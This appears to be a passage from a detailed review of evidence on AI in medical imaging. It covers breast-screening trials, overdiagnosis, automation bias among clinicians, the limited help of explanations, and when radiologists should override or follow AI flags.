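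Newer software isn't always better at recognising the cancers that radiologists miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version of Transpara that MASAI used with a later one. The later version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. Among interval cancers, which radiologists had not caught, the share with the top score stayed at about 45%.

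### Scans that no radiologist reads

The most direct test of whether software can work without a radiologist is to let it clear scans by itself. In a Spanish trial, 31,301 women had their mammograms read in two ways. Two radiologists read every scan as usual. In parallel, the software classified low-risk scans as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the remaining third with AI support. The researchers could use the usual readings to check the scans the software had cleared.

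AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the AI strategy used in Spain found 15% more cancers but also recalled nearly 15% more women. Recalls rose slightly in MASAI, but almost all the additional women recalled had cancer, whereas in Spain false alarms rose along with the cancers found. A programme with few radiologists might accept more false alarms in order to find more cancers with less work, but more healthy women would then be called back for tests.

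Eisemann and colleagues estimated the effect of the same idea in PRAIM, where the software tagged 56.7% of all scans as normal. They calculated that if no radiologist had read these scans, the AI group's detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than the other group's, with 15% fewer recalls. This policy would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists in the AI group found among the scans tagged normal. The additional cancers found through the safety net would outnumber those 20, but the women whose cancers were missed would not be the women who benefited, and each would have a scan on file that no doctor had looked at.

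### Cancers that a mammogram can't show

Better reading can prevent only some interval cancers. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Radiologists who reviewed the mammograms saw no sign of cancer in 82 cases (69%). Dense tissue probably hid some of these tumours, and others may have grown after the scan.

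The Swedish ScreenTrustMRI trial used software to decide which women should have a more sensitive test. UA.News' *Sweden* reports that the software assessed 59,810 women whose mammograms had been read as normal and picked out 4,555 as high-risk. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,315 of these high-risk women to be offered an MRI scan or to have ordinary screening, and followed them for 27 months. They counted a cancer as detected late if it appeared between screens, was an invasive tumour larger than 15 mm, or had reached the lymph nodes.

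Late detection fell from 26 women per 1,000 to 5. Hall (2026) reports the same difference, more than fivefold, in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*. Offering an MRI to about 48 women would prevent one late diagnosis, which is a good result for a screening test. However, these rates are based on few cases. If the two groups were about equal in size, there were roughly 17 late cancers in one and three in the other.

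The MRI found these cancers, and the software, AISmartDensity, chose which women to scan. The women it rated as low-risk had slightly under three late cancers per 1,000, so it separated the groups well. But the trial didn't compare its choices with a simpler rule, such as offering MRI to all women with very dense breasts. AISmartDensity is still a research tool without approval for clinical use.

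### Other scans and general-purpose models

The evidence is thinner outside breast screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* finds that the evidence that AI helps doctors spot disease is strongest for mammography and colonoscopy (a camera examination of the bowel), because both have randomised trials. For bleeding in the brain, the prospective study by Savage and colleagues measured how many of a detector's flags were correct. A hospital can't learn from that result how many more bleeds its radiologists would find with the detector, or whether patients would recover better.

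Estimates of how many normal chest X-rays software could clear come from accuracy studies. The Spanish mammography trial is a better model for testing this use of software, because it compared the whole strategy with ordinary reading and counted recalls as well as cancers.

The breast screening studies here all used programs built for mammograms, so their results don't show whether a general-purpose chatbot that can answer questions about an uploaded scan would do as well. Even if such a model outscored radiologists on a set of test cases, the gap between reader studies and real screening suggests that its lead could shrink or disappear in practice. It would also need to keep false alarms low among thousands of healthy people, which a test made up mostly of difficult cases can't measure.

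### Overdiagnosis

Finding more cancer can harm people as well as help them. *Evaluating the Impact of Age on Prostate Cancer Overdiagnosis*, which covers the PSA blood test, defines overdiagnosis as detecting a disease that would never have come to light in the patient's lifetime without the test. The same idea applies to scans. An overdiagnosed woman may have surgery and radiotherapy for a cancer that would never have troubled her. Nobody can identify her afterwards, because her outcome looks the same as that of a woman whose life the treatment saved.

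Much of the concern in breast screening is about ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that become invasive in only some cases. In PRAIM, using AI raised the adjusted rate of DCIS from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. The rate of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance. More than half of the additional cancers were therefore DCIS.

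MASAI's results are more reassuring on this point. Of the 76 additional cancers in the AI group, 53 were invasive. The lowest grade of DCIS, which is the least likely to progress, did not increase, and about half of the additional DCIS was the highest grade. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's paper interprets the small, invasive tumours as a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis.

That may be too optimistic, because invasive cancers can also grow slowly. Of the 53 additional ones, 33 were grade I, which look the least aggressive under the microscope. Some would probably have become dangerous eventually, especially in younger women, but a small grade I tumour might never have harmed a 74-year-old woman with heart disease.

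The interval cancers raise a similar doubt. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer over the next two years. If AI had simply found dangerous cancers sooner, we might expect a much larger drop. The other 65 (a rough figure, since chance affects both numbers) could be cancers that the next screen would have found up to two years later, or cancers that would never have been diagnosed. If most are the first kind, the AI group should have fewer cancers at its next round of screening.

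Overdiagnosis can also make a screening method look more sensitive than it is. MASAI calculated sensitivity by dividing the cancers found at screening by the sum of those cancers and the interval cancers. If the 76 additional cancers had all been harmless and AI had prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to 338 ÷ (338 + 93), or 78.4%, which is most of the increase to the 80.5% that the trial reported. This extreme assumption is almost certainly false, but the calculation shows that the rise in sensitivity alone doesn't establish whether the women benefited.

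Finding a dangerous cancer early doesn't always lengthen a patient's life. Suppose a woman would have discovered a lump at 60 and died of the cancer at 70. If a scan finds it at 57 and she still dies at 70, she survives 13 years after diagnosis instead of ten but doesn't live any longer. Other women would have been cured even with the later diagnosis. Screening saves a life only if treatment would have come too late without it, and we can't tell how many women that applies to from the number of cancers found.

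None of these studies has shown an effect on deaths. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, told The Straits Times that researchers measure interval cancers instead because mortality takes so long to evaluate. A much larger trial has begun in Britain. According to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites are due to take part over three years. The trial will test whether most scans need only one specialist instead of two, and a specialist will still look at every scan.

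## Why do clinicians accept wrong advice from a system?

In most trials so far, clinicians could reject the system's output. That protects patients only if clinicians notice when the output is wrong, and in experiments they often haven't, especially if they were less experienced. They accept wrong output partly because these systems are usually right, which makes accepting their advice reasonable in most cases.

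A system can mislead clinicians in two ways. In an error of commission, the clinician follows wrong advice, for example by injecting too high a dose or recalling a healthy woman because the software marked her mammogram. In an error of omission, the clinician misses something because the system didn't flag it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) limits errors of commission to cases where the clinician had information that contradicted the advice. Under that definition, if a nurse injects a slightly excessive dose and nothing in the chart suggests a problem, she has relied on a faulty system but hasn't shown automation bias.

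### Why deferring is tempting

Suppose a system correctly says whether a head scan shows a bleed 95% of the time, a junior doctor is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The system will be right and the doctor wrong on 19% of scans (0.95 × 0.20), and the doctor will be right and the system wrong on 4% (0.05 × 0.80). If the doctor knows nothing else about the case, she should side with the system whenever they disagree, because it will be right about five times in six. Her accuracy then rises from 80% to 95%, but she also makes every mistake the system makes, including those on the 4% of scans she would have read correctly alone.

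To do better than the system, she has to work out which disagreements belong to that 4%, which takes time and skill. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, report that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot on a scan in seconds, while a doctor who doubts a sepsis model's recommendation may have no practical way to check it.

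Clinicians with heavy workloads have less time to check a system's advice. Rohan Khera and colleagues wrote in an editorial, quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, that time pressure would probably make automation bias worse. Van Zyl cites reviews that found more automation bias when people had to decide quickly.

Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, may also play a part. In a study of skin diagnosis, people deferred more to an AI system when they saw its recommendation before making up their own minds. One of the researchers, Xu, says in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that this happened with physicians as well as laypeople.

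Each correct answer also makes the next one easier to accept. A radiologist who has seen the software get 200 scans right has good reason to trust it on the next one. But those 200 scans are weak evidence of how well it will handle a rare disease or a new scanner.

People defer to other people in much the same way. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. A second radiologist who knows the first one's opinion may also defer to it when it is wrong, which is a good reason to keep double reading independent.

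### Wrong suggestions on images

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that an AI system had suggested a rating for each scan, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

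| Radiologists | Ratings correct when the suggestion was right | Ratings correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that rated a scan as more suspicious than it was.

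These figures don't carry over directly to practice. As Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers didn't compare these ratings with radiologists' performance without AI. Correct suggestions probably raised the figures in the middle column, so the harm from wrong suggestions, compared with unaided reading, is probably smaller than the gap between the columns. The radiologists also knew that no patient depended on their answers.

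The error rate was also unrealistically high. With 30% of the suggestions wrong, the inexperienced radiologists were right about 62% of the time overall. If only one suggestion in 50 had been wrong, and each wrong one had been just as likely to mislead them, they would have been right about 78.5% of the time. But people who rarely see errors may stop looking for them, so each wrong suggestion could do more harm in practice than in the experiment.

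Studies of other automated advice in healthcare suggest that clinicians do accept wrong advice. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease care, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had misread as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. In another study, wrong alerts from prescribing software increased prescribing errors overall.

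*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment with the comparison that Dratsch and colleagues lacked. Nine readers looked at 20 scans of the brain's blood vessels both with and without AI marks. Some marks were false alarms that flagged harmless variations as possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst). Inexperienced readers rated these harmless cases as unremarkable 63.3% of the time without the marks and 23.3% with them. The rate fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and didn't change for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain.

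Wrong advice can mislead nurses and physicians outside radiology too. *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* covers 223 of them, who made 1,338 decisions about whether images of wounds showed maceration, skin damage caused by too much moisture. Whether the AI was right affected their accuracy more than anything about the clinicians did. Liu and colleagues say that correct advice made a right answer ten times as probable, while wrong advice reduced accuracy to well below the unaided level. Probability can rise tenfold only if people were right at most 10% of the time without advice, so the figure probably refers to odds. In that case, someone with a 50% chance of being right alone would have about a 91% chance with correct advice.

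The most recent breast-imaging experiment seems to show that training can protect clinicians almost completely against wrong AI advice. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. The researchers randomly assigned each resident correct estimates for some cases and wrong ones for others. Among the ten junior residents, the share who chose the right next step, such as a biopsy, fell from 77.3% with correct estimates to 45.3% with wrong ones. Among the ten senior residents, it fell only from 90.7% to 89.3%.

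The junior residents' accuracy fell furthest in the cases that mattered most, cancers that the AI called lower-risk. They chose the right step in 48% of these cases, compared with 92% when the AI was correct. They also kept moderate trust in the wrong estimates, while the senior residents' confidence in them fell sharply.

But the senior residents had an easier task than the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment. They read written descriptions instead of images, so they didn't have to find the abnormality. The wrong estimates were also off by at least 33 percentage points, so a resident who knew what the described features normally mean could notice the error. On a real mammogram, the suspicious features may be faint and the software's error much smaller. Two radiologists decided the right answers because the patients were invented and had no biopsy results.

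### Missing what the software missed

A missing flag can mislead as much as a wrong one and be harder to question, because there is nothing on the screen to check. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers from the British screening programme to assess 60 mammograms without AI, then again with Lunit's program at least six weeks later. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. The test set included 14 cancers that the program had failed to mark.

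For those 14 cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from ten cancers found to five or six. Any memory of the scans should have helped in the second round, so it probably doesn't explain the fall. An eye tracker recorded slightly fewer fixations per second on these cases with AI (0.44, down from 0.47). This is consistent with a less thorough search, though the change is tiny compared with the drop in sensitivity.

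False alarms had the opposite effect from the one found in the aneurysm experiment. On 14 healthy scans that the AI had marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with three AI marks, two scoring 35 out of 100 and one scoring 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly picked out an area for recall without AI, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them. If so, the readers used the AI's output in the same way for healthy women and women with cancer, but this helped only the healthy women.

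The researchers suggest that manufacturers should set cut-offs to miss fewer cancers, since readers can dismiss false marks. But a lower cut-off puts more marks on healthy scans, and reading took 34 seconds with four or more marks, compared with 25 with none.

The test set greatly exaggerates how often this situation arises. In the earlier example of 10,000 women screened, the software missed 12 cancers. If readers' sensitivity for those 12 fell as much as it did here, they would overlook about four more cancers than without the software, but its flags might help them find more than four others. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, where half of 150 mammograms showed cancer, readers distinguished cancers from healthy scans better overall with AI. The extra cancers found in MASAI are also a net gain, because the total already reflects any cancers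 that radiologists overlooked when the software rated them as low-risk.

### Do explanations help?

If clinicians could see why a system reached its answer, they might notice when the reasons were bad. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read about patients whose lungs were failing, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely the cause was to be pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. They assessed two cases alone, three with predictions from an ordinary AI model, and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half also saw heatmaps of the areas on the X-ray that had influenced the model.

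In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe how the bias worked. One model, for example, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmap could then highlight low bone density, which is common at that age but isn't a sign of pneumonia. This should have been a strong hint that the model was using the wrong information.

| Change from the clinicians' accuracy alone (73.0%) | Prediction only | Prediction with heatmap |
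|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, and the confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the difference could be due to chance. A moderate benefit is still possible, but even a 7.2-point gain would leave clinicians less accurate than they were alone. The table also shows that the biased model lowered accuracy much more than the ordinary model raised it. Without explanations, the AI's harm would cancel out its benefit if only about one in five predictions came from the biased model.

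It is hard for a clinician to infer from a highlighted bone that the model is using age as a shortcut. Many explanations are also only approximate. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguishes methods that people can follow directly, such as regression, from those where a second model estimates afterwards what the first one relied on. The warfarin equation's calculation is itself the explanation, and anyone can check it, but an estimate made afterwards can look sensible even if the system used something else.

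Explanations haven't helped clinicians much in other studies either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports on 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain MRIs. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with a visual explanation added, but the gain from the explanation could have been chance. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that clinicians in the skin study did best with the prediction alone. Non-experts trusted a language model's explanations whether they were right or wrong, and found vague ones more convincing.

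*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a way to test whether clinicians use the explanations that come with dosing advice. Clinicians chose insulin doses alone, then with a suggested dose, then with the suggested dose and an explanation that the researchers had secretly scrambled. This part of the study covered only ten cases. A larger version could show whether clinicians read the explanations or are simply reassured by having them.

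### Wrong advice from a chatbot

A language model can always give a fluent explanation, even when its answer is wrong. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out a randomised trial of how far physicians defer to ChatGPT. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. One group could consult error-free suggestions while working through six cases, while the other group's suggestions contained serious errors in three cases. In their report, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the researchers say it was unknown whether trained physicians were still vulnerable to automation bias when they could choose whether to use the model.

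The newsletter AI-Rx reports mean diagnostic accuracy of 73.3% in the group with planted errors and 84.9% in the other group. It gives the difference as 14 points, which is presumably an adjusted estimate, since subtraction gives 11.6. The averages cover all six cases, only three of which had planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, accuracy on the cases with errors was about 23 points lower in the group that saw them.

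The trial shows that a course, the freedom to ignore the chatbot and the right to reject its answer weren't enough to protect these physicians from automation bias. AI-Rx concludes that automation bias "isn't an education problem", but the trial doesn't support this. Every physician in it had taken the course, and an untrained group might have done even worse.

### Loss of skill

Clinicians need their own skill to catch a system's errors, and they could lose some of it by always working with one. *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study that tested this directly, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). It followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies performed without AI, in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after.

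Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients. The confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the link with AI remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences.

This result is worrying, but the study design can't establish that AI caused it. Nobody assigned the software to centres at random, and the patients, the season or something else at the centres may have changed. Van Zyl calls the result a 6% decline in diagnostic accuracy, which is too strong, because the detection rate also falls if fewer patients have adenomas. A study that followed similar centres without AI over the same six months would be much more convincing.

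Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may have kept their skill but searched less carefully after getting used to a system that did part of the searching. Three months seems a short time to lose a skill built up over years. Less careful searching would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but just as bad for the patient whose adenoma was missed. Nobody knows yet whether the effect lasts or whether radiologists would show it too.

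AI can also raise detection while it is running. The same review describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and 40.4% when they did not. A clinic that always had working software might therefore still find more adenomas than it would without AI, even if its doctors lost some skill. The loss would matter most when the software was unavailable or failed to flag something.

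Liu and colleagues worry more about trainees, who may never develop the skill, a problem they call "never-skilling". A student who always asks a chatbot for the possible causes of breathlessness may not learn to tell a heart problem from a lung problem. Never-skilling has less direct evidence behind it than loss of skill among experienced doctors. But the junior residents in the breast-imaging simulation show how badly someone can do when they have the software's answer but know too little to judge it.

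### Which remedies work?

Asking clinicians to record their own reading before they see the system's advice is perhaps the best-supported remedy, though the evidence isn't strong. The skin study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, suggests that the order matters. According to MIT, the clinicians in the study generally resisted wrong advice well, but Xu says that even physicians deferred strongly when a language model's explanation came first. MASAI and PRAIM both used a version of this remedy, holding back the software's marks until after the radiologist's own reading. Neither compared this with showing the marks straight away, so we can't tell how much the order contributed to their results.

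Making their own reading first doesn't stop people from deferring to the software afterwards. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms, then saw the software's result and could revise their answer. Some changed their rating because the software had pointed out something they had overlooked, but others did so because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only how confident they felt, trust in the software was the main reason. Recording the first reading lets a hospital see how often this happens, and it may affect whom jurors blame. But a first reading takes time, and working out every insulin dose by hand before looking at the suggested one would remove much of the system's benefit.

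Showing a system's uncertainty can tell clinicians where to spend their effort, but only if the displayed confidence tends to be lower when the system is wrong. Dratsch told RSNA, the North American radiologists' society, that systems could display the probability of each output. However, the junior residents in the simulation did see a percentage, and the wrong percentages misled them. Liu and colleagues say that language models express high confidence whether or not they are right. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, describes a randomised trial in which physicians learn the chatbot's overall accuracy and see a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. This signal could also mislead physicians if the colours don't track the chatbot's errors.

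Dratsch also suggested making clinicians feel accountable for their own decisions. None of the experiments above tested this suggestion, and a busy clinician who feels accountable still needs time to check the system's advice.

Training with planted errors could plausibly help, but there is little evidence that it does. The physicians in the chatbot trial had taken a general AI course and were still misled. Liu and colleagues propose more specific training, giving students AI-generated lists of diagnoses in which some options sound right but don't fit how the body works. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students had a lecture on AI's limits and then practised with a chatbot. A convincing test would give some clinicians practice with planted errors and others an ordinary course, then compare how many new errors each group caught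 months later.

Ordinary specialist training may protect clinicians from wrong advice more than lessons about AI do, since the senior residents in the breast-imaging simulation and the most experienced readers in the aneurysm study resisted it best. If planted errors are much more common in training than in practice, clinicians may also learn to distrust a system that is nearly always right, and ignoring correct advice can harm patients too.

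## When does overriding the system help the patient?

Overriding a system makes sense when the clinician has relevant information the system lacks, or has reason to think the patient is unlike those it was built for. The expected harm of acting on the output must also be greater than that of rejecting it, given how likely and how serious each mistake would be.

Suppose a formula calculates an insulin dose for a dinner containing 60 g of carbohydrate, but the nurse sees that the patient has left half of it. At one unit per 15 g, the suggested dose is 2 units too high. If each unit lowers glucose by 20 mg/dL, the patient would end up 40 mg/dL below the target. The nurse has information that the formula lacks, and should reduce the dose. A doctor also has good reason to doubt a warfarin dose for a child if the equation behind it was built on data from adults. A general feeling that a dose looks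 high is a weaker reason, because the system may already have accounted for the cause of that feeling.

Sometimes a clinician should not act on the system's output even when it is right about the disease. Some programs use ultrasound to predict whether a thyroid cancer has spread to lymph nodes in the neck that look normal. Li and Wang point out that a 2025 American guideline advises against removing these nodes as a precaution for most small, non-invasive cancers. The operation can permanently damage the nerve to the voice box or the glands that control calcium, so a surgeon may fully accept the prediction and still decide not to operate.

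### A flag that is probably false

The harm of a miss can be so large that a clinician should follow up a flag she thinks is wrong. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, express the rule in terms of odds. If p is the probability of disease, the clinician should follow up when

p ÷ (1 − p) > harm of a false alarm ÷ harm of a miss

In a hypothetical clinic, 45% of the head scans that a program flags for a bleed actually have one. A radiologist there misses 10% of bleeds and correctly clears 95% of scans without one, and her mistakes are unrelated to the program's. Out of 1,000 flagged scans, 450 would have a bleed, and she would miss 45 of them. She would also clear about 523 of the 550 false flags. So about 8% of the flagged scans that look normal to her (45 of roughly 568) would have a bleed.

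The flag is therefore probably false. But suppose that a missed bleed is 50 times as harmful as an unnecessary repeat scan, and that the repeat scan would find the bleed. For every 100 patients like this one, dismissing the flag would miss 8 bleeds, which is as harmful as 400 unnecessary scans. Rescanning everyone would mean 92 unnecessary scans. She should dismiss the flag only if the chance of a bleed is below 1 in 51, or about 2%.

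The answer changes if her mistakes overlap with the program's. If the program mostly catches obvious bleeds, she might miss only 2% of the bleeds it flags instead of 10%. She would then miss 9 bleeds among about 532 flagged scans that looked normal to her, or 1.7%, and could reasonably dismiss the flag. In practice, radiologists rarely know how much their errors overlap with the software's.

Two radiologists can also agree on how likely a flag is to be right but disagree about whether to override it, because they weigh the harms of a miss and a false alarm differently. Agarwal and colleagues studied radiologists' decisions about two kinds of finding on chest X-rays and calculated that the typical radiologist treated a false alarm as half as bad as a miss. A radiologist with those values would follow up only if the chance of disease was above one in three, and would dismiss a flag with an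 8% chance of being right.

### Radiologists who underuse good advice

The best evidence that clinicians override too much comes from an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which 227 professional radiologists read past chest X-rays from 324 patients. Radiologists saw the image alone, with an AI system's estimated probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI used only the image. The researchers judged accuracy by agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists.

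The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of its estimates with theirs would have been more accurate still. Seeing the AI's estimates brought the radiologists' own figures about 18% closer to the AI's, but didn't make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, however, reduced the radiologists' error by 4%, which supports the idea that clinicians have useful information the software lacks. But the panel had also seen the history, which may have made it easier for radiologists who saw it to agree with the panel.

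Agarwal and colleagues then estimated how radiologists combined the two sources of information. Ignoring random variation, their result is roughly

new odds = (strength of the AI's evidence)^0.26 × (radiologist's own odds)^0.88

Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of disease (odds of 0.25), and the AI's output should multiply the odds by 16. If that evidence is all new to her, the correct odds are 4, or an 80% chance. With the weights above, she ends up at only about 38%. If she follows up only when disease is more likely than not, she wrongly rejects the advice.

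Underweighting alone can't explain why the AI made some readings worse, because moving too little in the right direction is still better than not moving at all. The researchers found that radiologists also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance at 60%, while the AI puts it at 30%. The AI's lower estimate already takes account of the shadow, so it should probably make her less confident. If she treats it as separate evidence, she becomes more confident instead, because 30% is three times the usual rate.

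The researchers estimated that this mistake would push radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings, and the AI did make them less accurate in those cases. More generally, the AI improved radiologists' accuracy when it predicted with high confidence that a disease was absent, and reduced it when its prediction was uncertain.

These results are compatible with automation bias, because a radiologist can give the AI's advice too little weight overall and still accept a wrong answer from it in a particular case. The participants saw 50 example cases with the AI's output before they started, which gave them more chance to learn how it performs than many experimental subjects get. As in most such experiments, their answers did not affect any patient's care.

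*Learning from an Unknown DGP*, a 2026 experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI advice, also found that participants gave the AI too little weight. Its re-analysis of the radiologists' data suggests the same, but this is only partial confirmation because it uses the same readings. The paper's estimates suggest that people give the AI more weight when they believe it is more accurate. Telling clinicians how accurate a system is may not be enough, however, since Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists were given performance figures and still underused the advice.

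The lack of an average gain extends beyond chest X-rays. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a review of studies of layered breast X-rays, found no significant improvement when junior or senior radiologists had AI assistance. The review could have missed a small benefit, and the gains in MASAI show that a well-designed screening programme can do better.

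### Who gains from the advice?

The effect of AI assistance can vary widely between radiologists even when it averages zero. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 radiologists from the same project across 15 chest X-ray tasks. They measured error on a 100-point scale, as the gap between the radiologist's probability and the expert panel's. AI increased error by about 1.3 points for the radiologist it harmed most and reduced it by about 1.4 points for the one it helped most. Without AI, the radiologists' errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

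Years of experience, a specialty in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools didn't predict which radiologists would gain from AI. Weaker radiologists didn't consistently gain more either. A careless analysis would have suggested that they did, because someone who happens to do badly on a few cases without AI will usually do better on them the next time, with or without help. Yu and colleagues avoided this error by measuring skill on one set of cases and improvement on another.

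The experiments on automation bias found that experience often protects people from wrong advice. But the total gain from advice also depends on how much someone benefits when it is correct, and an experienced radiologist may have less to learn from correct advice or be quicker to reject it.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed all 227 radiologists, whose average accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it. He found a pattern that Yu and colleagues had not. Radiologists gained more from AI if they were better calibrated than others of equal accuracy, or less accurate than others of equal calibration. Calibration here means how closely a radiologist's average confidence matched how often she was right.

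This makes sense, because deciding when to override requires a realistic idea of one's own ability. A radiologist who is right 80% of the time but feels 95% sure will reject too much good advice. The evidence is tentative, though. The differences were only about half a percentage point for a typical difference in either trait, and they weren't statistically significant when Martin looked only at an approximation of Yu and colleagues' sample. Martin also co-wrote the earlier study whose findings he was testing. Still, a hospital that wants to know whose overrides to trust would probably learn more by comparing radiologists' confidence with their results than by looking at their years of service.

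### Human-AI teams against AI alone

A person who can accept or reject every AI output can match the AI's accuracy by always accepting. So when the person and the AI together do worse than the AI alone, the overrides must have done more harm than good. Comparing the two is therefore a useful test of human judgement.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments, from medicine and many other fields, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. The result depended heavily on which one that was:

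| Better performer alone | Team compared with that performer (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Human | +0.46 |
| AI | −0.54 |

Vaccaro and colleagues discuss a set of experiments in which people used AI to spot fake hotel reviews and identify birds. The AI alone was right 73% of the time on both tasks. On the reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so their overrides lost a net 4 correct answers per 100. On the birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so their overrides gained a net 17 per 100. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

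A 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern for generative AI in an almost entirely new set of studies. Across 420 papers, human-AI teams beat people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the much smaller group of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, teams fell short of the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.35. The exact figures deserve some caution because AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand. Still, the figures are reassuringly close to those from the earlier review, which people carried out.

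A hospital can't use either average to predict how its own radiologists will do. The studies varied enormously, and many used students or online workers. Participants also usually had the same information as the AI, while a doctor can examine the patient. Still, the pattern makes it risky to assume that adding a human reviewer will improve a system that is already more accurate than the reviewer.

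### Overrides in practice

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied what radiologists did with real patients at eight sites of a US health system. Between 2019 and 2022, the sites introduced a program that looks for blood clots in the lungs on CT scans. When the program found a likely clot, it moved the scan to the top of the list and showed an alert with a heatmap. The study covers 117,063 scans from before and after the program was introduced.

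Radiologists rejected about 30% of the program's flags in the first year and about 12% by the second. They diagnosed a clot in only 2–3% of the scans it didn't flag. But scans without a flag are far more common, so the two kinds of override happened about equally often. Radiologists rejected a flag on 1.7% of all scans and diagnosed an unflagged clot on 1.6%.

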